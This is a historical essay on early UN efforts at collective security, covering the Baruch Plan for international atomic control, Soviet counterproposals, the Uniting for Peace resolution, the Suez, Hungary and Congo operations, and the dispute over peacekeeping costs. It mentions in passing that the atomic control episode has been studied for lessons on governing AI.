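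The size of the proposed force fits this view. Even 300,000 troops could not have defeated the Soviet army, which still had millions of men. The force could have stopped a small or medium-sized aggressor, and the Soviet estimate of 125,000 troops would have been enough in many such cases. The long-range American bombers are harder to explain this way. Washington justified them by the need to act quickly at a distance, while Moscow suspected that they might be used against the Soviet Union.

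Most states were not permanent members, and the force could still have been valuable for responding quickly when one of them attacked another. The veto should even have made the talks easier, since no permanent member had to fear that the Council would order an attack on it. But the Cold War made the effect of the veto much worse, because as more of the smaller states gained a protector among the five permanent members, the Council had fewer possible targets on which all five could agree.

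The veto also meant that the great powers would lose little by giving up the force. None of them expected it to protect them from another great power, and each could still defend itself and its friends without the UN. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union therefore lost much by holding to its position on strict equality of contributions, which the Soviet Union insisted on and the United States refused. Small states without a protector had the most to lose, and they had no seats on the Military Staff Committee.

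The veto could also stop the Council from acquiring a force. The Council is a party to each Article 43 agreement, and a decision to conclude one is hardly procedural, so any permanent member could presumably veto it. Even if the other four powers had been ready to promise troops on their own terms in 1947, they could not have made an Article 43 agreement over Soviet objections. They could only have promised the troops to one another, outside the Council's control.

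## The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946–1948

In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous part of atomic energy production. States that broke its rules would face penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Governments have seldom offered an international body so much power, and people who want a similar authority for artificial intelligence still cite the plan as a model. The plan never took effect, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, received far weaker powers.

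The UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how to control the new technology. Its twelve members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the bargain behind the Commission, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union struck in Moscow in December 1945. The Soviet Union got a rule that the Commission would answer on security questions to the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. In return, the Americans got a rule that the work would proceed in stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began. By the summer of 1946, the American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over both the veto and the stages.

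### Why the consultants distrusted inspection

The American plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The committee relied for technical advice on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The board's best-known scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The two groups published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946.

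The consultants thought a ban on bombs would fail if every country could develop atomic energy and inspectors were the only check. Reactor fuel and bomb material came from the same ores and went through many of the same processes, so an inspector who found a country separating uranium would have to judge what its government intended to do with the product. Inspectors would also have to track the material from the mine onward, because a government could divert it at any step.

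Inspection would take a large staff, and the consultants doubted that a good one could be found. Only people active in atomic research would recognise a new route to a bomb, and few of them would want to spend their careers policing other people's plants. The consultants also expected large numbers of foreign inspectors to cause friction and to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report warned mainly of rivalry between nations. If every country ran plants that it could convert to making bombs, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to start a secret programme of its own. Better inspectors might reduce the suspicion, but countries would still have plants they could convert.

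### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the plants that separated uranium or made plutonium. It would also do research, including on weapons, so that no government could overtake it. Countries could still carry out activities the consultants considered safe, such as operating small research reactors, if the Authority licensed them.

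Under this system inspectors would no longer have to judge a government's intentions. Only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, so any national mine would break the rules, whatever the ore was for. Other countries would also learn of the breach early, since mining is the first step towards a bomb.

Inspectors would still have to search for hidden mines and plants. The consultants suggested that the International Court of Justice or a similar body might decide whether the evidence justified a search. They thought a weapons programme was too large to hide for long. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, gives some reason to doubt this, because it surprised most American intelligence analysts and military planners. But no foreign surveyors were working in the Soviet Union, as they would have been under the consultants' plan. Prospectors also later found uranium where nobody had expected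 it in 1946, so the Authority would have had more ground to watch than the consultants thought.

The weakest part of the scheme was the line between safe and dangerous work. The consultants wanted to let countries run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, to which the Authority would add another isotope that made it unsuitable for bombs. They admitted that a skilled country could remove the additive with great effort. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for lessons about AI, notes that other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical and that later experience has not supported it. Without denaturing, power reactors would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run most of the world's atomic industry.

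The Authority's plants would have to stand on some country's territory, and the government there might seize them. So the consultants wanted to spread the plants in a "strategic balance among nations". If one government took the plants on its soil, others would have comparable plants on theirs and could start making bombs too. The seizure would also warn them, because a government could hardly expel an international staff in secret. One consultant imagined a ruler of Ruritania sending soldiers to take over a plant. The ruler would still need about a year to make a bomb, and in that time the other member countries would go to war against him with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first.

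Spreading the plants would give more governments something to seize. When the UN Commission considered the idea in 1947, its members wanted the treaty to specify where plants and stockpiles would go, because they thought the question too important for world security to leave to the Authority.

The consultants proposed no penalties. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of Acheson's committee, had told them to leave that subject to the Security Council. They assumed that a serious violation would probably lead to war, and Lilienthal accepted that their plan was only a warning device.

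### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan at the UN. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. He and his advisers, most of them from banking, made several changes to it before he addressed the Commission's opening session on 14 June 1946.

The most important change was punishment. Baruch thought that a warning gave little security unless something followed it. His delegation listed the offences that would count as serious:

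- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or operated under its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

The Security Council would decide how to respond, and Baruch said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

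The Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed penalties when Baruch consulted them, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. The military chiefs were divided. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz supported them. Truman approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto, which his government had defended at San Francisco.

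Baruch also reduced what the Authority would own. Mining companies had lobbied him against international ownership of mines, and the mining engineer on his team thought it would be difficult to manage. In Baruch's version, governments and private firms could keep their mines under the Authority's "dominion", which could vary from place to place. The Authority would own the uranium and thorium after extraction, and own or manage the activities that endangered world security. It would license and inspect the rest.

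This change had a practical reason: some countries obtained uranium as a by-product of other mining and would not have handed over whole mines. But it required more inspection, and Acheson had warned Baruch's team that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard.

Wu shows that the sequence of stages, which began with a survey of raw materials, predated Baruch, although Zaidi and Dafoe count it among his changes. The consultants had already named the survey as a necessary first step. Acheson's committee had also made them add a section on stages, which they did reluctantly because they feared it would show distrust of other nations. Baruch insisted on stages too, but he added very little detail.

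### What each side would have given up, and when

The American proposals did not include a timetable. The table shows the order in which the two countries would have made their main concessions.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Discloses the theory that delegates need in order to negotiate | Has no comparable duty to disclose |
| Survey of raw materials | Keeps its bombs and its plants | Admits surveyors and reveals its uranium and thorium |
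| Transfer of dangerous activities | Hands over plants and know-how as the Authority becomes ready for them | Gives up any plants of its own and the right to build more |
| Full control | Gives up its bombs | Has no bombs to give up |

American officials feared disarming first and then finding that the Soviet Union had cheated. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept large forces. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser to Truman, argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. If the United States gave it up in stages and the scheme collapsed early, it would still have the only working plants and the engineers who knew how to run them. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

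Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, explained the Soviet side of the problem better than Soviet delegates did. He argued that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium supplies. The plan asked Moscow to disclose this information at the start, after which Washington would decide whether to proceed. Truman removed Wallace from the cabinet after Wallace publicly criticised American policy.

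Information about Soviet uranium was particularly valuable. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union needed twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good ore. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. From a survey, he would have learned whether he was right, and American planners might have learned what to bomb in a war. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the sequence as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have stopped after the survey having given up little.

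The Soviet Union also could not tell when the last stage would come. Baruch said that once the control system was in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. The Commission's majority later said this would happen once safeguards "provided security for all participating states". They wanted the Commission to decide when each stage was complete, but the Soviet Union and its ally Poland had only two of its twelve votes.

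Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from about seven bombs in January 1946 to more than a hundred in 1949. Halting production on the day the survey began would have been a fairer exchange, and it would not have required the United States to give up any bombs. Acheson's letter introducing the report had left the date of a halt to the government, but the American delegation never named one.

### Gromyko's counterproposal

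Andrei Gromyko answered Baruch for the Soviet Union on 19 June by proposing a treaty in which states would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons. They would destroy all existing weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and pass laws within six months to punish violators severely. Gromyko also wanted to keep the Security Council veto unchanged and to create two committees, one to plan the exchange of scientific information and one to study how to make states comply.

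Under the Soviet plan, the United States, the only country with bombs, would have had to destroy them before anyone had agreed on a system of control. The Soviet Union itself recognised that nobody could guarantee a later agreement on control. The plan also contained almost nothing that could force a government to obey, since a government that built bombs in secret would have had to prosecute its own officials for following its orders.

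Gromyko was still defending this order two years later, as the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) records. He argued that the only possible purpose of control was to enforce a ban, so states had to agree on the ban first. His argument shows that a treaty on control needed to include a ban, but not that the ban had to come first, because states could have put both in one treaty and brought them into force together.

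Gromyko also answered the objection that some states might break the ban. He said that any international agreement could be broken, and that countries could not have normal relations without agreements. But if a state breaks a trade agreement, its partners can usually retaliate later, while a state that had destroyed its bombs and then discovered a rival's secret stock might have no safe way to respond.

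| Step | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | The Authority's own staff run the dangerous plants and mines | The Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects the rest, including mines | A committee would study methods |
| Deciding on a breach | Seizure or unlicensed dangerous work is a breach in itself | The treaty lists serious violations | National law, or the Security Council with the veto |
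| Ordering a penalty | Not covered | The Security Council, without the veto | National law, or the Security Council with the veto |
| Carrying it out | Not covered, though the consultants expected war | Member states | Each state against its own violators, or member states |

Baruch's plan was the most independent of the three on paper, because the accused state could not block the penalty. But other governments would still have had to carry it out.

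### The talks in the Commission

In July Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said that inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. That month, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The tests are unlikely to have strengthened Soviet faith in the American promise to give up such weapons.

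The delegates then asked a committee of scientists whether effective control was possible. The scientists, who deliberately left politics aside, replied in October that they found no scientific reason to think it was impossible. The Soviet member called their conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the information was incomplete. Most of it came from the United States.

Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, published in 2020, show how the Soviet leadership managed its position that autumn. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist in the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov on 12 October that the Soviet Union was conducting a "passive defense" and looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly on 29 October as a device to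 preserve the American monopoly. He warned that other countries might answer American bombs with atomic bombs of their own, "and perhaps something else".

On 7 November Molotov reported to Stalin that the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for ignoring international control. He suggested adding a demand for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later, commenting only that control of atomic energy should be separate from control of arms reductions, since the first would be permanent and the second temporary.

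This was a real change from Gromyko's speech in July, but it committed the Soviet Union to little. Inspection bodies within the Security Council system would presumably have been subject to the veto, and Molotov did not say where they could go. The cables show that both men followed the public argument closely, but they contain no evidence that either wanted an agreement.

At the end of December 1946, the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Wu and the Wilson Center both place this vote in the Commission. Some accounts, including that of Zaidi and Dafoe, wrongly place it in the Security Council, which had only eleven members, too few for the twelve counted in this vote. The UN published the report as "First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council, 31 December 1946",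 so the Commission had voted by that date.

The abstentions did not block the report in the Commission, but the Soviet Union could still veto its adoption in the Council. Baruch resigned after the vote. In March 1947 the Council sent the subject back to the Commission.

During 1947 the Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments, which the Commission did not accept. One called for destroying finished and unfinished bombs but included no provision for the nuclear fuel inside them. The US delegate replied that control of the fuel was the real issue, since the danger would remain after the bomb mechanism was destroyed. The Soviet delegate would not discuss control separately from destruction, and the members could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

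The two sides moved a little closer on inspection. The Soviet Union now accepted periodic visits to declared plants but still refused to let inspectors live in the country. The majority complained that the Soviet proposals hardly dealt with hidden plants. The majority's own proposals, in the Commission's second report of September 1947, would have allowed searches almost anywhere. To limit abuse, inspectors would in some cases need a warrant from a national or international court, which could issue one only if it found reasonable cause. The Soviet Union voted against this report, and Poland abstained.

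In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission declared an impasse and asked the Security Council to suspend the Commission's work. The Soviet Union soon vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to six, with four abstentions, but only as a recommendation. The talks continued at the Assembly's insistence until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

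### Whether the veto mattered

Several of Baruch's American critics thought the veto was not worth fighting over. Wallace argued that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they wished, up to declaring war, with or without a veto. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was "strategically irrelevant".

This is largely true of a violation by the Soviet Union itself. Suppose Soviet troops had seized the Authority's plants in their country and the Council had voted nine to two to punish them. The Council had no force of its own, because the talks on a UN armed force were failing at the same time. The United States and its allies would have had to fight another world war to recover the plants. Their decision would have depended far more on their chances of winning and the danger of waiting than on the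 Council's vote.

The argument is weaker for a violation by a smaller state. Under the ordinary rule, either the Soviet Union or the United States could have vetoed penalties against an ally that built a bomb. Without the veto, the Council could have ordered every member to stop trading with the offender. That might have been a serious penalty for a small country, and imposing it would not have required a war.

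Wallace also did not address a legal difficulty. The Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a country that is only building a bomb has not attacked anyone. Other states would therefore have needed either the Council's authority or a new legal argument to use force against it. In July 1946 the American delegation suggested that the atomic treaty might widen the definition of an armed attack to include certain preliminary steps. That could have given Washington much of what it wanted without changing how the Council voted, but it would also have made preventive war easier to justify, which was a considerable risk.

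Baruch's clause also had a legal weakness. His delegation argued that it did not violate the principle of great-power unanimity, because states would accept it freely and only for atomic matters. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, thought it would not have changed the veto power in the Charter. If so, a permanent member could presumably have broken its promise and cast a valid veto.

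The Soviet Union nevertheless had reasons to resist. It was usually outvoted in the Security Council, and a resolution against it would have given UN approval to an American war. Gromyko also refused to weaken unanimity "in any degree" on questions of peace and security, because an exception for atomic energy might have led to others.

Voting in the Authority itself might have been a more useful subject to discuss. A Soviet amendment of 1947 would have let the control body decide on inspections by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought that this was politically much less sensitive than the veto and that American negotiators should have asked which cases the Soviet Union meant. Neither government alone could have stopped an inspection approved this way, which would have made it easier to establish the facts, whatever the Security Council did later. Wu blames Baruch for the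 missed opportunity, but Baruch had already resigned, so his successors were at least as responsible.

The US government soon returned to its older view of the veto. In June 1948 the Senate supported removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes and the admission of new members. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained that the great powers remained unwilling to let others send their troops into action. Baruch's clause might therefore have faced opposition in Washington even if Moscow had accepted it.

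### Why the talks failed

The veto clause is the least convincing explanation for the failure of the talks. The Soviet Union also rejected international ownership, which Gromyko called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and inspection on the scale the majority wanted. Both disagreements continued after Baruch left. Bechhoefer objected that the clause let the Soviet delegates oppose the plan for the wrong reason. They could defend the Charter, which many states respected, and say less about why they would not open their country to inspectors.

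The dispute over the order of disarmament and control was harder to solve. The United States would have to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union its secrets, and each wanted the other to go first. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot make its promises believable. The Soviet leadership held to its preferred order in internal instructions as well as in public. A draft directive to the delegation from November 1948, published with the cables, stated that proposed quotas for atomic production would be useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

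Soviet secrecy made every version of control harder. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, thought the government was hiding its postwar weakness as well as the brutality of its police. Foreign inspectors would have seen how much the country had to rebuild, and American leaders might then have taken a harder line. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal what an enemy needs for an attack. They find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied American planners without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

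The political writer Joseph Lieberman suggested that Moscow might have accepted inspectors if Washington had recognised Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Wu rightly calls this impossible to prove or disprove. Such a deal would at least have required the Americans to offer something the Soviet Union wanted, and in their internal discussions they paid little attention to what Moscow might accept.

Stalin's bomb programme is stronger evidence that the plan had little chance. He began a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so the terms of the Baruch Plan cannot have caused it. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Gromyko had a reputation to protect, but his account fits the timing and the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors. It also reflects poorly on him, since it implies that he had argued for a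 ban that Stalin did not intend to keep.

Gromyko explained Stalin's attitude by saying that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". A good deal of evidence supports this view. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. Baruch and his team thought they had offered as much as American security allowed, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. Groves's estimate that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb also made failure seem less risky. Bush and Conant had correctly predicted three or four years, but Groves controlled much of the secret information and had more influence on Truman.

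The same secrecy hid the weakness of the American arsenal from those planning its use. A military plan of January 1946 assumed the United States had 196 bombs, about 28 times the real number.

At least part of the American effort was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the consultants who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report believed in it, and that many scientists and much of the public took the idea of international control seriously after Hiroshima. Official support was wide but weak. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, turned to cooperation after the bomb failed to help him in negotiations with Moscow, and he set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his department. Such supporters had little reason to persist when relations with Moscow worsened. Because the plan would take effect in stages, Washington also risked very little by offering it, so the offer alone is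 weak evidence of how far Washington would have gone.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. They admit that one case cannot show how much each cause mattered. Stalin's programme and American reluctance to disarm would probably each have been enough, and if so, a better negotiator than Baruch could not have saved the talks. The changes they say might have allowed an agreement include Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 and the two sides having equal military strength. Equal strength would have made a fair exchange of weapons easier to find, but the Soviet Union would still have had to let inspectors in.

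## Action through the General Assembly and the dispute over who pays, from 1950

In January 1950 the Soviet delegate walked out of the Security Council. The communists had won the Chinese civil war a few months earlier, but the Nationalist government still held China's seat, and the Soviet Union refused to attend until the People's Republic replaced it. The boycott was still going on when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June.

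The Soviet delegate was absent and could not cast a veto. According to the United Nations University's *Origin of Uniting for Peace* (2024), the Council passed three resolutions in about two weeks that gave the United States authority to lead the fighting. The Council found a breach of the peace and called on North Korea to withdraw. It then recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack, and asked those that sent troops to put them under American command. The Soviet Union later called the resolutions illegal because the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council did not reverse them.

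The Council could only recommend military help, because no government had promised it troops under Article 43. Sixteen countries sent combat forces, and the United States supplied by far the largest foreign contingent. President Truman had announced American air and naval support for South Korea hours before the Council recommended help. The United States would probably have fought without the resolution, although the Council's approval helped it recruit allies.

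The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August, when it was his country's turn to preside, and in September he vetoed an American draft that condemned North Korea's continued defiance. By then, American officials had concluded that the Council would do no more about Korea. They were looking for a way to act through the General Assembly, where they could count on a large majority and no country had a veto.

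### The Uniting for Peace resolution

The Assembly adopted the American proposal on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to five, with two abstentions. Petersen, an American political scientist, notes that people once called it the Acheson Plan, after the US secretary of state, and that chance events in the Korean War partly shaped its details.

The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950) applies when a state seems to have threatened or broken the peace, or to have committed aggression, and the Security Council fails to act "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members". Most lawyers think the threat of a veto is enough, according to the United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024). In an article also called *Uniting for Peace* (2014), Larry Johnson, a former UN deputy legal counsel, took the narrower view that a permanent member must actually cast a veto.

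If the Assembly is not already sitting, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours. In 1950 it normally sat only from September to December, so an aggressor could otherwise have had nine months before the next regular session. Any seven of the Council's eleven members (now nine of fifteen) or a majority of all UN members could call an emergency session. The Council's decision to call one is procedural, so a permanent member cannot veto it.

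The Assembly can then recommend "collective measures", including armed force, but force only against a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. For a threat to the peace, it can recommend only milder measures. The Assembly could presumably recommend an embargo on a country secretly building an atomic bomb, but not an attack on its nuclear plants.

The resolution also created a Peace Observation Commission of fourteen states, including all five permanent members, to report from areas of tension. The Assembly could send it to a state only with that state's consent. An aggressor could therefore keep observers out of its own territory, though they might still learn a good deal from the victim's side of the border.

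To carry out its recommendations, the Assembly asked each member to keep units in its national forces that could "promptly be made available" to the UN. The request was much weaker than Article 43, since it did not bind anyone and governments could still use the units for their own defence. Governments would release the units only "in accordance with [their] constitutional processes", which for many meant deciding again when the Assembly asked. A Collective Measures Committee followed up the request, but only a handful of governments named specific units. Many others replied that they needed their forces in Korea or for the defence of their own region.

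A separate part of the resolution recommended that the Council find a way to apply Article 43 as soon as possible. According to the United Nations' record of practice, the Council never considered this recommendation.

The Soviet Union objected that the procedure was illegal, since Article 11 of the Charter requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs "action" to the Council. Supporters answered that Article 24 gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, which implies that others have some too. The resolution claimed no power for the Assembly beyond what the Charter had already given it. Its main practical effect was to let a majority of governments name an aggressor quickly, even if permanent members objected.

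Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, and the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council draft calling on them to leave. In January 1951 the Council unanimously took Korea off its agenda, so that no one could object that the General Assembly was interfering in a dispute the Council was handling. The Assembly then found that the People's Republic of China had engaged in aggression, and in May it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic goods. But the UN troops in Korea were already under American command, and the Assembly had no control over how they fought.

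### Suez and Hungary, 1956

The General Assembly held its first two emergency special sessions within days of each other, and their very different results show how much it depended on the great powers.

Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956 under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions in the Council calling for a withdrawal, but they could not veto its decision to call an emergency session of the Assembly. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire on 2 November. Two days later it asked the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, to plan a force to supervise the ceasefire "with the consent of the nations concerned".

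Hammarskjöld had no usable standby list, so he had to ask governments for troops afresh. The resulting United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) had about 6,000 soldiers at its largest, from ten countries, none of which was a permanent member of the Security Council. The soldiers were allowed to shoot in self-defence but not to drive anyone out of Egypt. Israel refused to have them on its side of the border, so they patrolled only the Egyptian side.

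Britain and France left by Christmas, and Israel the following March. The Assembly's votes embarrassed them, but American pressure probably mattered more. The United States refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. UNEF made the withdrawal easier because the invaders could claim to be handing over to the UN.

Meanwhile, Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary. After the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution in the Security Council, the Council called another emergency session of the General Assembly. The Assembly passed five resolutions that condemned the intervention, demanded a withdrawal and asked for an investigation. Hungary's new government did not let the investigators in, and the Soviet troops stayed. The United States was not willing to risk a war over Hungary, and the Soviet Union did not depend on American loans.

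Because UNEF relied on consent, it also had to leave when Egypt withdrew consent in May 1967. The Secretary-General, U Thant, agreed to remove it, and war between Israel and its neighbours broke out less than three weeks later. He had no legal right to keep the force in Egypt, and two of the main contributors, India and Yugoslavia, wanted to take their troops home, but critics still accused him of giving in too quickly.

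### A larger force in the Congo

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Its army mutinied within days, Belgian troops intervened, and the mining province of Katanga declared itself a separate state. The Congolese government asked the UN for help. On 14 July the Council authorised Hammarskjöld to provide military assistance, and the Soviet Union voted in favour.

Soviet support ended in September, after the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, lost a power struggle. Moscow thought UN officials had worked against him. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution in the Security Council, and the Council then sent the matter to another emergency session of the Assembly. The Assembly reaffirmed the force's mandate and asked Hammarskjöld to continue taking "vigorous action".

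The operation, known by its French initials as ONUC, went much further than UNEF. In February 1961, after Lumumba's murder, the Council allowed it to use force as a last resort to prevent civil war. In November the Council let it use force to arrest foreign mercenaries. ONUC had almost 20,000 troops at its peak, and they fought several battles in Katanga before the secession ended in January 1963.

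The UN operation in the Congo (ONUC) came close to enforcement, but its target was a breakaway province, not a state, and the Congolese government had invited the troops. According to a later United Nations survey of practice under Article 43, Hammarskjöld argued that ONUC was essentially an internal security operation and had nothing to do with the agreements in that article. Several governments replied that the Council was still using force to maintain peace, even in a civil war, so Article 43 applied. They also complained that the Secretary-General had chosen the contributing countries, although Article 48 gives that choice to the Council.

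### Who should pay

Governments cared about the legal category partly because it determined who would pay. The Assembly had divided the cost of both forces among all members. ONUC cost about $10 million a month in 1961, more than the UN spent on its entire regular budget. The Soviet Union and its allies refused to pay for either force. France paid for UNEF but not for ONUC, and many poorer countries fell behind on their payments.

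By the end of 1961 the UN was running out of money. The Assembly decided to borrow up to $200 million by selling bonds to governments. According to a United Nations record of a later committee debate, Norway's parliament voted without dissent to buy twice the expected amount. The Assembly also asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether the costs of UNEF and ONUC were "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17 of the Charter. That article obliges members to pay such expenses in the shares the Assembly sets.

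France had proposed an amendment asking the Court to consider whether the underlying decisions conformed to the Charter. The Assembly rejected it, and governments then disagreed about whether the Court could consider the question anyway.

The Soviet government argued that only the Council could create and fund armed forces, through Article 43 agreements that would settle the costs in advance. It thought Britain, France and Israel should pay for UNEF, and Belgium for ONUC, because it blamed them for the crises. France argued more narrowly that the Assembly can only recommend that members take part in a military operation, so it should not be able to force them to pay for one by putting the cost in its budget.

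The French argument was the stronger of the two. A state loses part of its right to refuse to send troops if it must pay for other countries' troops. But if every government could refuse to pay for operations it had voted against, the UN could hardly plan any.

### The Court's answer

In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to five that members had to share the costs.

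The majority began with the word "expenses". Article 17 refers to the UN's expenses and budget without limiting either to administration, while another paragraph of the same article refers to the "administrative budgets" of specialised agencies, so the drafters evidently knew how to limit such terms. The judges therefore asked whether the spending served one of the UN's purposes. If it did, they would presume that the UN had the power to undertake it. Even if the wrong UN organ had approved an operation, the cost could still be an expense of the organisation, much as a company may have to honour a contract that the wrong manager signed.

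The judges then interpreted "action" in Article 11 as coercive action against a state, which only the Council can order. The Assembly must refer questions that need such action to the Council. UNEF and ONUC were not coercive action against a state, because the governments concerned had consented to UNEF and the Congolese government had invited ONUC. The Assembly could therefore recommend and finance operations of this kind.

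This also answered most of the argument about Article 43. The judges added that the Soviet reading would fail even for real enforcement. A state negotiating an Article 43 agreement could insist that the UN pay for transport or ammunition, and the Assembly would then have to divide that cost among the members. Nobody could estimate every cost years ahead, since the Council might, for example, decide to help a country whose economy suffered from sanctions on its neighbour. The judges also refused to accept that the lack of Article 43 agreements had left the Council "impotent in the face of an emergency situation".

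Three of the five dissenters came from countries that were refusing to pay. They were the Court's Polish president, Bohdan Winiarski, and its Soviet and French judges. Winiarski thought the majority had made it too easy to justify spending. He argued that the Charter's drafters had carefully limited what each organ could do, so an operation was not lawful merely because it pursued one of the UN's purposes. Vladimir Koretsky, the Soviet judge, said the Assembly had taken over powers that belonged to the Council. José Luis Bustamante y Rivero of Peru thought the Court could not decide whether members had to pay without first examining whether the resolutions were valid.

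Some of the nine judges in the majority also had doubts. Jean Spiropoulos of Greece wrote in a declaration attached to the International Court of Justice's opinion that he accepted its conclusion but not all its reasoning. Gerald Fitzmaurice of Britain, in a separate opinion, doubted that a state should have to pay for optional activities it had voted against, such as some forms of aid. He still voted with the majority because he counted peacekeeping among the UN's essential tasks.

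The opinion helped the UN finance peacekeeping, but only because the judges found that these forces were not taking enforcement action against any state. It gave much less support to any force the Assembly might recommend against an aggressor. The Assembly accepted the opinion by a large majority in December 1962. But advisory opinions do not bind governments, and the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay.

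### How a member loses its vote

Article 19 of the Charter contains the only penalty for not paying. A member has no vote in the Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can still let the member vote if the failure to pay is due to "conditions beyond the control of the Member", such as a natural disaster. The article does not affect a member's vote in the Security Council.

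Suppose the UN charged a country $10 million two years ago and $12 million last year. Its limit is then $22 million.

| Arrears | Vote in the Assembly | Payment needed to recover the vote |
|---|---|---|
| $21.9 million | Keeps it | None |
| $22 million | Loses it | Any amount |
| $30 million | Loses it | Just over $8 million |

A country can therefore stay in debt indefinitely if it keeps the debt just below the limit. It can also refuse to pay for particular activities for years before reaching the limit. If its dues stay the same and it withholds a fifth of them every year, it will take ten years to get there. The Soviet Union kept paying most of its share of the regular budget, so it did not reach its limit until 1964, more than seven years after it first refused to pay for UNEF.

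### The Assembly that did not vote

When the Assembly met on 1 December 1964, the Soviet Union owed more than $50 million, nearly all of it for the two forces. Several of its allies had also passed their limits. France owed about $17 million and would pass its own limit in January.

The United States argued that Article 19, under which a member in this position "shall have no vote", applied automatically. The Soviet Union replied that it did not owe the money and that only a two-thirds majority could suspend a member's rights. The wording favoured the American reading. But the Soviet government hinted that it might leave the UN if it lost its vote, and most members did not want to test the threat. Many newly independent countries also did not want to take sides.

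The Assembly avoided the problem by not voting. For nearly three months it passed only decisions that nobody objected to, including a temporary budget. When countries competed for a seat on the Security Council, delegates told the Assembly's president privately whom they preferred. Albania demanded a normal vote in February 1965. The Assembly rejected the demand by 97 votes to two, with 13 abstentions, and the United States allowed this one vote by treating it as procedural.

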